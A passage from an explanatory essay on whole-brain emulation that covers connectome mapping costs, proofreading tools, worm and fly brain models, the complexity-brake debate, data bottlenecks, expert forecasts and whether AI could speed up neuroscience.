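| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | 120,000 | small fraction proofread |

Between the worm and the adult fly, the largest complete map grew 470-fold in 38 years, a doubling every 4.3 years. A trend line drawn a year earlier, from the worm to the fly larva, would have shown a doubling every 11 years. Extended to the mouse, the faster rate gives a complete map in about 2062, while the slower one gives a date after 2180. The trend is no use for forecasting because a single new map changes it this much.

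The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen more slowly than the cost of computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish, in 2025 dollars, halving about every five years. They based this trend on only three large projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, plus experts' estimates of current costs. The price of sequencing a genome fell about 180,000-fold in little more than half the time it took the cost of mapping a neuron to fall 165-fold.

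The cost curve also compares very different cells. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, even though the average cost per neuron in small animals has dropped to $100.

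### The price of a whole mouse brain

According to Schons, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that the imaging for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole project could take 17 years.

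Proofreading made up at least 97% of the cost. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to score whether joining two fragments would produce a realistic neuron shape. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. With that reduction, Wellcome's figures would fall to roughly $90–260 million for proofreading and $290–560 million for the whole project.

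PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour gives a similar answer. At that rate, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take 6.7 million hours. If those were all hours of proofreading, paid at $25 each, the cost would be about $170 million. But both calculations assume that the program does as well across the whole brain as on the samples used to test it.

Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue up to twentyfold in each direction. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses. Coloured dyes can mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly don't show. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is giving each neuron its own combination of proteins to dye, so that software can recognise the same cell by its colour on both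 sides of a gap.

Schons concludes from these advances that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions. The higher estimate is easier to defend because nobody has yet combined the necessary resolution and speed across a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion methods have reached about 20 nanometres, fine enough to trace every neuron in a sample of mouse cortex, but the fast microscopes that have imaged whole mouse brains did so at lower resolution.

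The official American plan is less ambitious. A programme that the National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (about 15 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Even the 2028 target would mean a fifteenfold increase in three years over the largest piece mapped so far.

### Forty years with the worm's map

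In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. The work took about fifteen years, much of it spent tracing cells on printed photographs with coloured pens. Schons estimates that a single computer chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers have therefore had both a map of the worm's wiring and sufficient hardware for forty years, but they still have no convincing emulation.

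The map lacks much of what a model needs. White's team combined sections from five worms, including a larva and a male, so the map doesn't describe any individual animal. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, but electron microscopes reveal little about which receptors a synapse contains. Without this information, a modeller often cannot tell how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

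Worm neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that spread to other cells. The worm makes more than 300 of these, and researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light while recording neural activity in the rest of the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because of chemical signals outside the synapses.

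Recording the missing activity is also difficult, because the animal bends and twists as it crawls, making each cell hard to track. One of the larger studies followed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each and recorded about 150 neurons, half the total, less than twice a second.

Existing models reproduce small parts of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling, but its builders had to borrow many electrical properties from other animals. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the model's neurons drive the body but receive no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, adds this feedback and moves towards a target in a realistic zigzag. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but did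 not represent the worm's senses or behaviour. None of these models learns as a worm does.

Critics of emulation often ask how anyone could emulate a larger brain when no one has faithfully emulated the worm's. Schons replies that the worm models had little funding and that much better data exist now. Larger animals may also be easier in some respects, since many worm neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, and a fish is easier to hold still. These are fair points that help explain the delay, but the worm still shows that decades can pass between a complete map and a faithful model, even when computing is no obstacle.

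### What the fly models got right

Map-based modelling has had its best results with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley used the adult fly's connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron added up its inputs according to the number of connections and whether they excited or inhibited it. The team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, let the activity spread, and compared the outcome with real flies.

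The model correctly predicted how known feeding and grooming circuits respond, and Schons describes its firing rates and rhythms as reasonably close to recordings. This is impressive for a model with so little information about individual cells. The result suggests that wiring alone can explain some reflexes, perhaps because only a few steps separate the taste neurons from the muscles that extend the mouthparts.

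The same year, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system. They set the wiring to match the connectome and found the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion. The model's cells then responded in ways that agreed with 26 earlier studies. Training on a task can therefore make up for some missing measurements, at least where researchers already know what a circuit is for.

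Neither model is an emulated fly. Most of the neurons in Shiu's model stayed silent during the feeding test, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate. The full report by Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Shiu, defines a "whole-brain" model as one with at least 90% of an animal's neurons, but their web summary requires 95%. Shiu's model has about 91% of the fly's neurons, so it meets only the full report's definition.

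Videos of virtual flies can impress viewers more than the underlying models justify. NeuroMechFly, a detailed simulated fly body, can walk, groom and fly by sight, but when Schons described it in 2025, it ran on control programs that engineers had designed with some inspiration from biology. Its developers planned to connect it to model neurons later. Once someone connects a brain model to such a body, lifelike walking will be weak evidence about the brain model unless it is clear how much of the movement the body's own controllers produce.

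### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, makes the best-known argument that neuroscience will not keep up with computing. It describes a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory repeats one simple circuit billions of times, whereas evolution has shaped the brain's circuits individually. Allen and Greaves concluded that understanding would advance irregularly, through unpredictable breakthroughs, rather than exponentially.

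Kurzweil replied within days that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain's design. He argued that the genome contains all the inherited instructions for building a brain and is far too small to describe every circuit separately. In his 2001 essay he had put those instructions at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He concluded that the brain must build itself by repeating a limited number of patterns, and that a scientist who understood them would not need to study every copy.

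The reply is more persuasive for designing an intelligent machine than for emulating a person. Kurzweil estimated that experience increases the information in a brain more than ten-million-fold, and an emulation of a particular person has to capture that information. Short instructions can also be very hard to interpret. The genome specifies proteins, which build a brain only through years of growth and interaction with the world.

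Allen and Greaves's argument is also limited, because copying a brain's parts, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose, would avoid much of the complexity brake. But the builders would still have to know which details matter. In the worm C. elegans, neuropeptides turned out to matter more than the wiring map suggested.

Large recordings have made brain activity look more complicated in some ways and simpler in others. Urai and colleagues describe a study of about 30,000 mouse neurons in which only about 18% of those in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns shown. A wider range of images raised the figure to as much as 70% in another study. Researchers also found that fidgeting affects activity across much of the brain, even while an animal concentrates on a task. But a few combined patterns often account for most of the activity related to behaviour.

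The complexity brake also has a measurable counterpart. When Stevenson and Kording used some neurons to predict the spikes of others, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the same pattern in newer models, which improve by equal steps as the data grow exponentially. Suppose accuracy rises by an amount b each time the number of neurons doubles, and that number doubles every T years. Then after t years

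accuracy = starting accuracy + b × t/T.

This is a straight line, so exponential growth in recording produces only linear growth in predictive accuracy. The relationship comes from recordings that cover a tiny fraction of the relevant cells, and accuracy should level off once they cover most of them. Better models could raise b. Unless they do, a forecaster cannot assume that brain models will improve as fast as the equipment does.

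### Why data is the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained". A simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable values, so a model of a whole fly brain has between 14 million and 1.4 billion. Researchers often cannot identify the right values from recordings alone, so they also need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

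The most useful data combine a recording and a wiring map from the same animal, but such data are very rare. Teams at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the zebrafish activity used in ZAPBench, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

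Even good data from small brains may not transfer to larger ones. Microscopes can image a preserved brain over several years, but researchers can record a living brain only as much as the animal can tolerate. Maps of mammal brains are therefore likely to be available long before recordings that cover them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, then using them to infer activity in mammals from maps alone. Schons calls this approach speculative. It depends on the same rules applying across species, which nobody has tested on this scale.

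Neuroscience also lacks the commercial feedback that kept Moore's law going, because nobody yet sells a product that depends on a complete connectome. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years. A single factory for TSMC's latest chips costs more than three times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so one large programme could change the whole field's pace. Past growth rates are a poor guide to what such a programme would achieve.

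Funding alone has produced disappointing results before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's later Human Brain Project had related goals and about €1 billion over a decade. The projects produced useful tools and partial models, including one of 4.2 million rat neurons, but researchers had to guess most of the connections.

### When do experts expect an emulation?

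*What are memories made of?* surveyed neuroscientists on when emulation would have an even chance of being achieved, and their median dates were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They expected emulation of the worm to come almost sixty years after its first map. Most respondents study memory and do not build emulations, so they may know the biological obstacles better than the latest scanning methods.

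Schons is more optimistic. In his 2026 essay, he expects an accurate model of a fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Even his latest human date, in the 2090s, is earlier than the survey's median.

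The forecasts differ partly because they rest on different assumptions. Schons's dates for mammals depend on earlier success and on funding that nobody has yet committed. He bases them on conversations with experts and guesses about technical trends. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they might behave like a typical human brain but would not emulate any particular person.

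### Could AI speed up neuroscience?

Advanced AI could bring about brain emulation earlier than all these dates. PATHFINDER has already greatly reduced the largest cost of a mouse connectome. Future systems might also design experiments, control microscopes and find the rules that connect brain structure to activity. Few people work on emulation, so AI systems that do research could multiply the field's workforce many times over.

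Schons doubts that such gains would extend to the whole process. Brain emulation involves dozens of sequential steps, many of them physical, and chemistry determines how long it takes to preserve, expand and stain tissue. Technicians also rely on practical knowledge that takes years to acquire.

In Wellcome's mouse estimate, an 80-fold reduction in proofreading makes the project about 25 to 38 times cheaper. Eliminating the rest of the proofreading would save less than half of the remaining cost, because the microscopes still have to image the brain. If AI instantly completed everything except the five years of imaging, a 17-year project would still take five years. A hundred microscopes could cut the imaging to one year, but someone would have to build and pay for them.

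Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. To find out how a mouse's synapses change as it learns over a week, researchers have to observe mice for a week. AI could run many such experiments in parallel and learn more from each, but the waiting times still add up when each experiment depends on the last one's result. AI would save the most time if it could predict outcomes well enough to make many experiments unnecessary, but training it to do that would require much of the data that neuroscience now lacks.
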